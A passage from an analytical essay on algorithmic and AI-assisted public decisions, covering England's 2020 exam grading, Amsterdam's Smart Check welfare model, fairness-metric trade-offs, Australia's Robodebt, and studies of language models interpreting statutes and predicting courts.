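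Across the country, 39.1% of A-level grades were lower than the teacher's prediction, nearly all by one grade, and about 2% were higher. Coyle reports that the downgrading particularly affected state schools in low-income areas, and that star pupils lost university places. Ofqual, however, found no evidence of bias against any social group. Both findings can be true, because Ofqual tested whether the link between students' backgrounds and their grades had changed since 2018 and 2019, and a model that preserves old differences between schools can pass that test.

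Ofqual had compared several models and chosen the one that best predicted past results without systematically affecting protected groups. It had also considered how easy each model was to run and explain. It then kept national results close to their usual pattern. Coyle writes that the government had not publicly stated its aim of preventing grade inflation, but Ofqual records that ministers announced it to Parliament in March. Ofqual also promised fairness, by which it mainly meant that a grade should represent the same standard at every school. Nobody had stated that a student's grade should not depend on how earlier students at the school had done. Exams had always ensured this, so nobody had decided how much grade inflation to accept in order to preserve it.

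Ofqual's accuracy tests could not settle that question. In 51 of the 55 A levels it tested, the model placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their real 2019 result. But Ofqual assumed in these tests that the rankings were correct, and it left schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject out of the figures. A student whose grade is one too low can also lose a university place.

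After a few days of public anger, the government gave way. Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) dates the decision to 17 August, and Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The government had in effect abandoned the aim it announced in March. At least 37.7% of A levels were at A or above, up from 25.2% the year before. The new grades were also unfair by Ofqual's standard, since students whose teachers had predicted cautiously lost out to those whose teachers had not.

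### Why measures of fairness conflict

Comparing each group's results with those of earlier years is only one way to measure fairness. Several other common measures conflict with one another when the trait a system predicts is more frequent in some groups than in others.

Suppose a welfare office uses software to flag applications for investigation. Four quantities describe how it treats a group of applicants:

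- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group's applications that contain a serious error.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged applications that really contain one.
- The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of applications with errors that the software misses.
- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of correct applications that the software flags.

In a group of *N* applicants, *pN* applications contain errors, and the software catches *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every error it catches, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV correct applications. Multiplying these two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the number of correct applications, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false-positive rate:

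FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, in a study of tools that predict reoffending. If two groups have different base rates, the first factor differs between them, so their FPRs differ when their PPVs and FNRs are equal. The table shows two groups of 1,000 applicants, each with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

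| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 500 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 300 | 120 |
| Applications flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Correct applications flagged | 200 | 80 |
| All correct applications | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | **40%** | **10%** |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the software misses the same share of errors in each. But someone in group A who filled in the form correctly is four times as likely to be investigated as someone in group B who did the same.

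The office could cut group A's false-positive rate to 10%, but only by giving up equality on another measure. If flags stayed 60% reliable, it would catch 15% of group A's errors instead of 60%. To keep catching 60%, it would have to make flags in group A about 86% reliable, and a flag would then be stronger evidence against a member of group A than against a member of group B.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if every flag is correct, but an agency cannot count on either. Better information could still reduce the conflict. If it raised the PPV to 0.9 in both groups and the software missed no more errors than before, the false-positive rates would fall to 6.7% and 1.7%. This would narrow the gap between the groups from 30 percentage points to 5 without worsening the other two measures.

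### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to choose between such measures when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which new welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019 and wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and outperform its caseworkers. It gave journalists the model's code and ran their tests on its own data, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports the results.

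The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city admitted that its training labels were open to subjective interpretation, which made them an unreliable ground truth. The past investigations were also unrepresentative, because more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

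Lighthouse Reports scored the first version of the model on four measures of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants on the second measure and against non-Dutch applicants on the other three. The city chose to equalise the third, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the second as a measure of efficiency that took too little account of the harm to vulnerable groups.

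This was a reasonable choice, but a model that wrongly flags the same share of each group can still put people who have done nothing wrong at greater risk in one group than in the other. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones merited investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged about 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 26% of the Dutch ones.

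To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the opposite. In tests, this nearly closed the gap between the two groups' false positive shares. But the share of flags that were wrong differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants than before, and the model's bias against full-time parents, a group the city had not checked, also grew. The mathematics rules out equality on every measure at once but allows improvement on several, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

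In the summer of 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the old process had, and was hardly better at picking cases that warranted investigation.

The model did badly on the fairness measure the city had chosen, so the conflict between fairness measures does not explain this failure. The excess investigations probably came from a threshold set too low, which the city could have fixed. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but a correction fitted to old cases may not have worked for new applicants.

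The people the model would score had opposed it from the start. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the role of the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. The council's criticism led them to use fewer variables and drop age, and Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits it with "valuable input" on the design. But the council's main request was that the city stop. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that using an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

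This objection was to scoring applicants for suspicion at all, so no choice of fairness measure could have met it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A welfare system is meant to support people in need and to refuse people who do not qualify. Smart Check mainly served the second aim, although the city also projected that it would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

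Elected politicians had little say in the project. City council members learned of it in the month the pilot was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party, thought the careful technical process had obscured political questions the city had never settled, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. Staff had wanted about another year to improve it. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, and had hoped to save €2.4 million a year. After the pilot, the city returned to screening by caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back to a biased process was also a decision.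 The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

### Who gets a home when there are too few?

Smart Check selected people for something unwelcome. Other systems are used to decide who gets something that many people need, such as housing. In those cases, the compromise may lie in the word "priority". A city can promise priority to families without saying whether single adults must wait until every family has a home, but someone has to decide this before software can allocate the homes.

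*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two possible answers. Under strict priority, the agency serves everyone in the first category before anyone in the second, and if supplies run out partway through a category, everyone in it has an equal chance. Under weighted shares, the agency reserves a fixed part of the supply for each category. Suppose 100 families and 100 single adults need homes, and the weighted system reserves 70% of homes for families. The table gives each household's chance of getting a home.

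| Homes | Method | Families | Single adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Strict priority | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | Weighted shares | 70% | 30% |
| 50 | Strict priority | 50% | 0% |
| 50 | Weighted shares | 35% | 15% |

With weighted shares, halving the number of homes halves everyone's chance of getting one, so a family is still a little over twice as likely as a single adult to get a home. Single adults get nothing under strict priority, whether or not the number of homes is halved.

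Moon and Guha's main result is about groups spread across the categories. Suppose 80 of the families and 20 of the single adults are refugees, and the other 20 families and 80 single adults are not. The agency treats everyone in a category alike, but refugees still do better because more of them are in the family category. Under strict priority, 150 homes would house 90% of refugees and 60% of the others, a ratio of 1.5. With 100 homes, the figures would be 80% and 20%, a ratio of 4. Under weighted shares, refugees would be about 1.6 times as likely as others to get a home, whether there were 100 homes or 50.

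Moon and Guha prove that under weighted shares this ratio stays essentially constant until there is enough for everyone in some category, after which it moves towards equality. They conclude that under strict priority it can grow without limit as resources shrink. However, it can become very large only if one group is almost absent from the top categories. In the example the ratio stops rising at 4, because below 100 homes only families receive any, and four-fifths of the families are refugees however few homes there are.

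The choice of statistic affects how serious a disparity looks. Suppose one group has a 40% chance of receiving help and another has a 1% chance. If a slightly larger budget raises each group's chance by one percentage point, the gap stays at 39 points, but the ratio between their chances falls from 40 to about 20.

Moon and Guha apply the two methods to shelter data from a large North American city, assuming that families come before single adults and that there is housing for 5% of people in shelters. Strict priority would house 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of everyone else. The gap is only about one percentage point, but it makes refugee claimants 26% more likely to be housed. With 70% of the housing reserved for families, the advantage falls to 13%.

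A disparity of this kind can be fair. If families need homes more urgently, strict priority sends homes where they do the most good. In the example with 50 homes, weighted shares would give 15 to single adults while 65 families went without. Moon and Guha do not oppose priority, and they acknowledge that their model covers one round of allocation under simplified rules.

Weighted shares can also go wrong when the size of a category changes. If the number of families rose to 300 while 100 homes were available, each family would have a 23% chance of a home and each single adult a 30% chance. A rule meant to favour families would then favour single adults until someone changed the weights.

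### Do officials do any better?

Supporters of automation reply that officials face the same conflicts, settle them out of public view and often make more mistakes than algorithms do. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) point out that people get tired, forget things and look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. They cite research showing that judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race, and that decisions on American disability benefits vary markedly between officials. They add that an algorithm's precisely stated goal could make it more accountable than an official with a vague mandate.

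Coglianese and Lai also cite estimates of what better prediction could achieve. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm deciding who gets bail could cut jailing by up to 42% without increasing crime. According to another estimate, machine learning could help environmental inspectors identify up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules.

The Dutch and English cases partly support this reply. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias only because it needed something to compare the model with, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. In England, some teachers were more generous than others, and a student could not have known whether a rival's teacher had been kinder. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue that an agency should judge a model against its current practice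 rather than an ideal, and that this comparison forces the agency to describe that practice openly.

De Unánue and Sobrino also draw on work by Rodolfa and colleagues, who found in several public policy projects that making predictions fairer often reduced accuracy almost not at all. Their explanation is that designers who vary the whole system, including its data and its definition of who is eligible, find more options on the Pareto frontier than they would with any single model. If so, some apparent conflicts between values result from poor design, and an agency should look for better designs before deciding which value to sacrifice.

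The evidence on bail is weaker than it looks because it estimates what an algorithm would have achieved, rather than measuring the results of using one. The only outcomes it includes are jailing and crime, so a judge who departs from the algorithm might be making a mistake or weighing something the study left out. Coyle adds that an algorithm might deny bail to a higher proportion of people from minority groups even as it reduced the total number of people in jail. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much each effect matters, which judges had been deciding case by case.

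The inspection estimate is more convincing because there is less dispute about its target, since a regulator checking for water pollution wants to find the polluters. But even a fairly clear target does not guarantee that a model will do better than the staff it replaces. Smart Check, for example, did not pick out better cases than the caseworkers. That comparison is rough because accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, while the Pulitzer Center account says a human reviewed the same applications.

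Coglianese and Lai suggest that a faulty algorithm may be easier to correct than many officials. This is plausible once someone notices the fault, but until then the fault affects everyone the system handles. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and Australia's Robodebt scheme issued unlawful welfare debts on a larger scale. English students were better placed than most to object because they all received their grades at once and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. A welfare applicant wrongly flagged by a model may never learn that others with similar files were not flagged.

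## Is the right reading of a law something a machine can optimise?

Ofqual and Amsterdam had to choose between aims that nobody had ranked. An agency that applies a statute may have an easier task, because the legislature has already decided what should happen. If every question about a statute had one right answer, designers could treat those answers as ground truth and build a system to match as many as possible. Legal philosophers have long disagreed about how many legal questions have a single right answer.

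### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the English philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and an edge of debatable cases, where whoever applies the rule has to make a choice. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that better drafting cannot remove the edge, because people who ban vehicles to keep a park quiet are thinking of ordinary cars. They have not decided how much quiet they would give up for a child's fun until a child arrives with an electric toy car. Interpretation at the edge therefore involves the same kind of trade-off as the emergency loan.

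Lon Fuller of Harvard replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that even the easy cases depend on a rule's purpose. Suppose veterans want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but nobody had memorials in mind when they passed the ban. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man has nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train, and another has lain down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Read literally, the law applies only to the tired passenger, though its purpose is surely to stop people like the man with the pillow.

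A follower of Hart can answer that the truck is still a vehicle, and that Fuller has only shown why a court might decline to apply a clear rule. Hart later accepted that an agreed purpose can help determine what a rule means. The dispute matters to system designers because, if Hart is right, a program can handle the core cases and pass doubtful ones to a person. If Fuller is right, the program cannot tell which cases are doubtful without some grasp of what the rule is for. A program that identified vehicles by checking a registration database would turn away both the memorial truck and a delivery van.

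Legislators can choose how much to settle in advance. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, from standards, such as a shop's duty to take reasonable care over spills on its floor. Rules are easier to predict but may produce bad results in unusual cases. Standards leave more to the person who applies them, which is one reason some statutes, including Germany's, do not allow full automation of decisions that involve discretion.

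### Writing the law as code

Rules seem well suited to code. New Zealand and France, among other countries, have tried "rules as code", in which officials publish a machine-readable version of a law, ideally written alongside the text. Drafters who work this way can find gaps early, because they have to specify a result for every combination of facts. One official version could also replace the separate ones that agencies and software firms now write.

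Programs written to enforce the same law can differ a great deal. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues (2013), in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, gave 52 programmers the speed readings from a car on an hour-long commute and the speed limits, and asked each to write a program that issued tickets. Some programs issued none, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. The number can depend on what a program counts as an offence. If the readings are 64, 66, 67, 64 and 66 miles per hour where the limit is 65, a program that counts each reading above the limit finds three offences, one that counts continuous spells of speeding finds two, and one that counts journeys finds one. A program that allows a few miles per hour of tolerance, as police officers often do, finds none.

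These programmers had no legal training, and their results were closer together when they worked from a specification that lawyers had reviewed. But lawyers disagree too. In *Converting Copyright Legislation into Machine-Executable Code*, Alice Witt, Anna Huggins and colleagues (2021) had legally trained people independently encode the same Australian provisions. The coders' versions were much more alike when they agreed on the key terms first, but they still interpreted the provisions differently.

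Agreeing on what a law's terms mean makes code consistent, but the code may still misread the law. A court may later reject the agreed meaning, as a Dutch court rejected the grant system's version of the travel rules. A legislature could prevent this by enacting the code as law, but judges would then have to interpret the code whenever an unforeseen case arose.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong over a rule that left almost no room for debate. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services used the scheme to look for people who had been overpaid unemployment benefit or student support. The law set these payments by the fortnight. Claimants reported their earnings for the past two weeks, and the payment fell as earnings rose. The tax office, however, mostly had annual figures for what an employer had paid someone. Staff used to investigate when that figure did not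 match a claimant's reports, and they handled about 20,000 cases a year. After automation, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week.

The letters asked people to check the annual figure online. Some had to find payslips from five or more years earlier to show when they had earned the money. If they could not, or did not reply, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and recalculated every payment. It then issued a debt, often with a 10% penalty. The department took money from people's tax refunds and passed some debts to private collectors.

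An invented case shows how this could create a debt where none is owed. Suppose the full benefit is $550 a fortnight, the first $100 of earnings doesn't affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A woman works for half the year at $2,000 a fortnight, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, when she earns nothing.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
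|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight of work | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due in each of those fortnights | $550 | $100 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,150 | $1,300 |

She correctly received $7,150. The software would calculate her entitlement as $1,300 and bill her for the other $5,850. Averaging is accurate when earnings are the same all year and least accurate for people in casual or seasonal work, who are also more likely to need benefits for part of a year.

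The scheme was unlawful because a person owed money only if they had been paid more than their entitlement, which depended on their earnings in each fortnight. A yearly average is not evidence of those fortnightly earnings. Deanna Amato, who had once received student support, challenged a debt of more than A$2,500 in the Federal Court. When the department recalculated it from her actual pay, it found that she owed A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt had no proper basis.

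Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class action settlement in 2021, said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and said no change in the law was needed. From 2017 members of the appeals tribunal set debts aside, but the department neither appealed nor changed its method, and tribunal decisions at that level were not public. In 2018 draft advice from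 an outside law firm also found the method unlawful, and the department left it in draft. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves while facing these debts. The commission's 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and independent scrutiny of the rules inside the software.

Robodebt's arithmetic was correct and it did not optimise anything, but its designers used average earnings, which the department could easily get, as a proxy for fortnightly earnings, which it would have had to investigate. An agency can lawfully automate even a clear rule only if it has the facts on which the rule depends. Lawyers gave a sound reading of the law in 2014 and officials went ahead anyway, so a better interpreter of statutes would not have been enough to prevent the scheme.

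### The case for asking a language model

Someone has to interpret a law before programmers can encode it. A language model can take the statute's own text as input, along with the facts in ordinary prose, so officials can try using it to apply standards as well as rules. American officials have built SweetREX, a tool that uses a language model to look for regulations that no statute requires.

Judges have experimented with language models too. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, heard a case about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. He asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word and described the result in a separate opinion, though ChatGPT's answer did not decide the case. Newsom argued that language models can help show how ordinary people use words because they have learned from so much everyday writing.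 *Generative Misinterpretation*, a critical article by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, notes that other supporters would let models decide whole cases.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) lists supporters' main claims: models could be more accurate than a judge with a dictionary, more consistent, and much cheaper. The comparison with dictionaries has some force, because judges can choose the definition that suits them. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) describes a Florida judge who struck down a mask requirement on public transport in 2022. The judge found two dictionary senses of "sanitation", cleaning things and keeping them clean, and chose the first.

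To call a model accurate, however, somebody has to say what its answers should match. Researchers have compared models' answers with court decisions, ordinary people's answers, and what legal doctrine requires. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Predicting courts

Court decisions are a convenient ground truth because they are public and plentiful. Clients also usually want to know how a court would decide. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the duty to keep a contract as nothing more than a prediction that you must pay damages if you break it.

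Early results were poor. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) had a model summarise 500 federal appeals that judges had decided two to one, with the names changed. They then asked each of three other models, all now old, 20 times per case which side should win. Even at their most predictable settings, Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The models agreed with the court between 46% and 54% of the time. A legal expert who compared pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis, only different weighing of the arguments. Some of the instability may therefore come from the difficulty of the cases, which had also divided the judges.

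Newer models pick the winning side much more often. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 110 US Supreme Court cases. Given only the facts and the legal question, the models agreed with the majority 91% of the time on average. Memorisation may explain part of this result, because the Court had decided all of the cases by June 2025 and the researchers, unlike Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, did not disguise them.

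Predicting individual judges was harder. Zheng and colleagues gave the models a profile of each judge's legal philosophy, drawn from past opinions, but withheld the judge's name. The models correctly predicted 83% of the answers of judges who wrote for the majority, but only 41% of the dissenters' answers. Their overall score was 62%, compared with the 50% they would have scored by ignoring the profiles. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with 71%. A model built to predict "the courts" might therefore predict majorities well but still be a poor guide to how the judge hearing a particular case will rule.

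Judges can also disagree so much that it is unclear what counts as the right decision. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares models with 123 retired judges who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. The paper measures accuracy against the judges' average sentence. This treats the differences between judges as noise, but some of them may reflect different views of what punishment is for.

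A judge cannot rely on prediction alone, because a forecast of what judges will decide does not give a reason for deciding that way. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that even a perfect forecast of a good judge's decisions would rest on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than on the reasons that make a decision right. The objection matters less for agencies, which have good reason to predict how the bodies that review them will rule. Had Australia's department taken its tribunal losses seriously, it would have stopped averaging incomes in 2017. But few people on benefits appeal, so a model trained on decided appeals would have little data on everyone else.

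### Matching ordinary speakers

Many American judges try to give a legal text its ordinary meaning, the one it would have for a typical speaker of English. One argument for this is that it is fair to people who have to obey the text without a lawyer's help. If ordinary meaning is the standard, a model's reading can be checked against survey answers. Pruss and Allen cite studies in which models' answers about whether buses, bicycles and ambulances are vehicles tracked the answers of 2,800 people fairly well.

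In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test with 138 insurance disputes. In one, a sculptor fills a bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her house. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". More than 1,300 Americans had already said whether the policies covered losses like this one. The researchers put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings, such as "yes or no?", "no or yes?" and "do you disagree that she is covered?"

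Three of the models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked "yes or no?". Out of 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute, only nine produced the same judgement under every wording. Some wordings contained double negatives that would confuse people too, so that figure exaggerates the problem. GPT-4, the best model, gave the same judgement in at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the disputes. On the plainest wording, it matched the majority of people 83% of the time after the researchers corrected for its general lean towards one answer, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

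Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond reading text and following instructions. Apart from GPT-4, all were small or medium-sized models that anyone can download, and none was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem before answering. The study is good evidence that reading a vast amount of text is not enough to make a model a reliable guide to ordinary meaning, but it is weak evidence about the systems an agency would buy now.

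More recently, Patel and colleagues asked 500 people and 26 models about 25 quantities that a court might have to judge, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should last or how many days the government may detain an immigrant before removal. About half the people gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the others gave the ideal amount. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers but varied less, and sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also tended to favour governments and companies, and were closer to the answers of people who were white, male, older or more educated. The researchers call these findings preliminary, but a bias towards the government would be a serious fault in a system that decides disputes between the government and its citizens.

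Pruss and Allen argue that even a perfect copy of public opinion would not settle what a law means. By one dictionary definition, a pushchair is a vehicle because it carries something, but most people would say that a park's ban on vehicles does not cover pushchairs. To choose between these readings, a judge must decide what the ban is for and how widely it should apply, which Pruss and Allen regard as a value judgement. They also doubt that polling the public, or a model that stands in for it, would make a ruling more democratic. A survey can still show that a judge is wrong about how people talk, but not that a court ought to follow the majority's reading.

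### Applying doctrine

The most impressive results come from tests whose answer lawyers can work out from the legal materials. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 US federal judges a case about a road accident. A woman had been badly hurt while a friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska did not. She and her friend lived in one state and the accident happened in the other, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied.

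Some of the judges imagined that they sat in Wyoming, where the rule was to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others imagined that they sat in South Dakota, which used a looser standard: judges there had to decide which state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers took this to be the state where both friends lived. The researchers also varied which friend seemed more sympathetic, making eight versions in all. The judges had 50 minutes and the full legal materials, and they chose the correct state 52% of the time.

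Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same materials to GPT-5, 25 times for each version, and it chose correctly in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 92% of the time, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 were right only half the time. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where the friends lived, which was right in South Dakota and wrong in Wyoming.

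An earlier pair of experiments had similar results. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 federal judges an appeal based on a real war crimes case. A relevant precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions. They were far more likely to uphold the conviction of an unrepentant defendant than of one who regretted the violence, though the defendant's character should not have mattered. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) found that GPT-4o's decisions followed the precedent and did not depend on the defendant's character, much like those of law students.

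GPT-5's 200 runs are repeated answers to eight versions of one problem, so they are better evidence that the model is consistent than that it can handle every kind of law. Still, the problem was realistic, with long and conflicting briefs, and Posner and Saran found no errors in the model's written reasons.

### Did the judges get it wrong?

Posner and Saran think that some judges may have mistaken the facts, most often the state where the injured woman lived. But such mistakes should be about equally common whichever result the law required. The table gives the share of judges who followed the law, averaging Posner and Saran's figures for the versions with a sympathetic plaintiff and a sympathetic defendant.

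| | Law required the cap | Law required full damages |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's rule | 67% | 88% |
| South Dakota's standard | 26% | 64% |

These figures average more than 52% because the versions did not all have the same number of judges. Each figure is based on only about 15 judges, so the differences are uncertain. Wyoming's law also differs from South Dakota's in content as well as form, so some judges may have preferred to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Even so, the judges followed the law less often when it denied the victim most of her damages, and the gap was wider under the standard.

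Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought the cap unjust. But in South Dakota, a judge who departed from the expected answer may still have followed the law, because the standard requires courts to consider where the injury occurred as well as where the parties live. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place there. That is a legal argument, and if the standard permits it, the researchers' answer for this version was not the only right one. GPT-5's perfect score would then partly measure how closely it agrees with the researchers.

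Wyoming's rule leaves no such room. A judge there who avoided the cap had either made a mistake or put justice ahead of the rule. Legal realists, who hold that policy and morality influence judges as well as rules do, would not be surprised, and some would approve. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down similar caps. Kansas's supreme court did so in 2019, soon after the experiment, so the judges who took part were uncomfortable with the cap before the law changed.

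The Kansas court, however, struck down the cap openly and gave its reasons. Most of the judges in the experiment did not mention what the cap would do to the victim, and the judges in the war crimes study did not mention the defendant's character. Departing from a rule can be proper if the judge admits to it and a higher court can respond. When a judge does so silently, outsiders cannot easily tell it from favouritism. For an agency that decides thousands of similar claims, this is a good reason to prefer a system that follows the rule, as long as someone else can hear the case for an exception.

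Ideally, one system could weigh both the legal rule and the justice of the individual case. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments on this, with about 50,000 decisions, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would do.

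More recent models may be better at this, although GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the rules more strictly than their predecessors. If they are not, the official who writes the instruction chooses between law and justice for every case at once, perhaps without realising there is a choice to make.

### What greater reliability would leave open

Grimmelmann and colleagues sort the problems with machine interpretation into two gaps. One is the reliability gap, which means that small changes to a question or a model's settings can reverse the answer. The evidence for this comes mostly from older models. GPT-5 followed the law every time when Posner and Saran reworded their instructions, but they had designed the case to have a clear answer. Nobody has shown that the newest models are equally consistent on questions that divide judges.

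The other is the epistemic gap, the question of whether a model's answers measure what they are supposed to measure. Greater consistency does not help with this. The article gives the comparison of a survey that asks cereal buyers about the temperature of the sun, which could give the same result every time and still be worthless as astronomy. Grimmelman and colleagues add that a well-argued opinion used to be a sign that somebody had worked through the problem, but a model can write one without doing so.

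Judges' written opinions are weaker evidence of this than the argument assumes, since the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's study left out of their reasons what had apparently moved them. Eric Posner nevertheless wants people to keep deciding close cases, because judges work within a system of appeals and political pressures that can hold them to account. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture in which he said that if a case is close enough to be decided by a coin toss, a person should toss the coin, because others can then dispute the result.

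Two models may each answer consistently and still give opposite answers. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes an experiment in which five models advised on whether to break a contract when a better offer came along and the other party would be fully compensated. Every model correctly calculated that breaking the contract became profitable once the new offer exceeded about $2,001. But GPT-5 advised breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Rizner works for a company that sells legal software, though this result does little to promote such products. An agency that changed supplier could end up reading the law differently even if its instructions stayed the same.

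Agencies could test models before buying them, but somebody has to write the test and mark the answers. Some researchers give part of this work to other models. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European human rights cases, used three language models to evaluate the work of a fourth. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) describes a proposal by Neel Guha and colleagues for public bodies to run independent tests, as the US standards institute already does for facial recognition. A public body would have less reason than a supplier to favour the product, but it would still have to decide which answers are correct, including whether to mark the judge who chose Kansas as wrong.

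## Can the public's answers to a consultation be scored?

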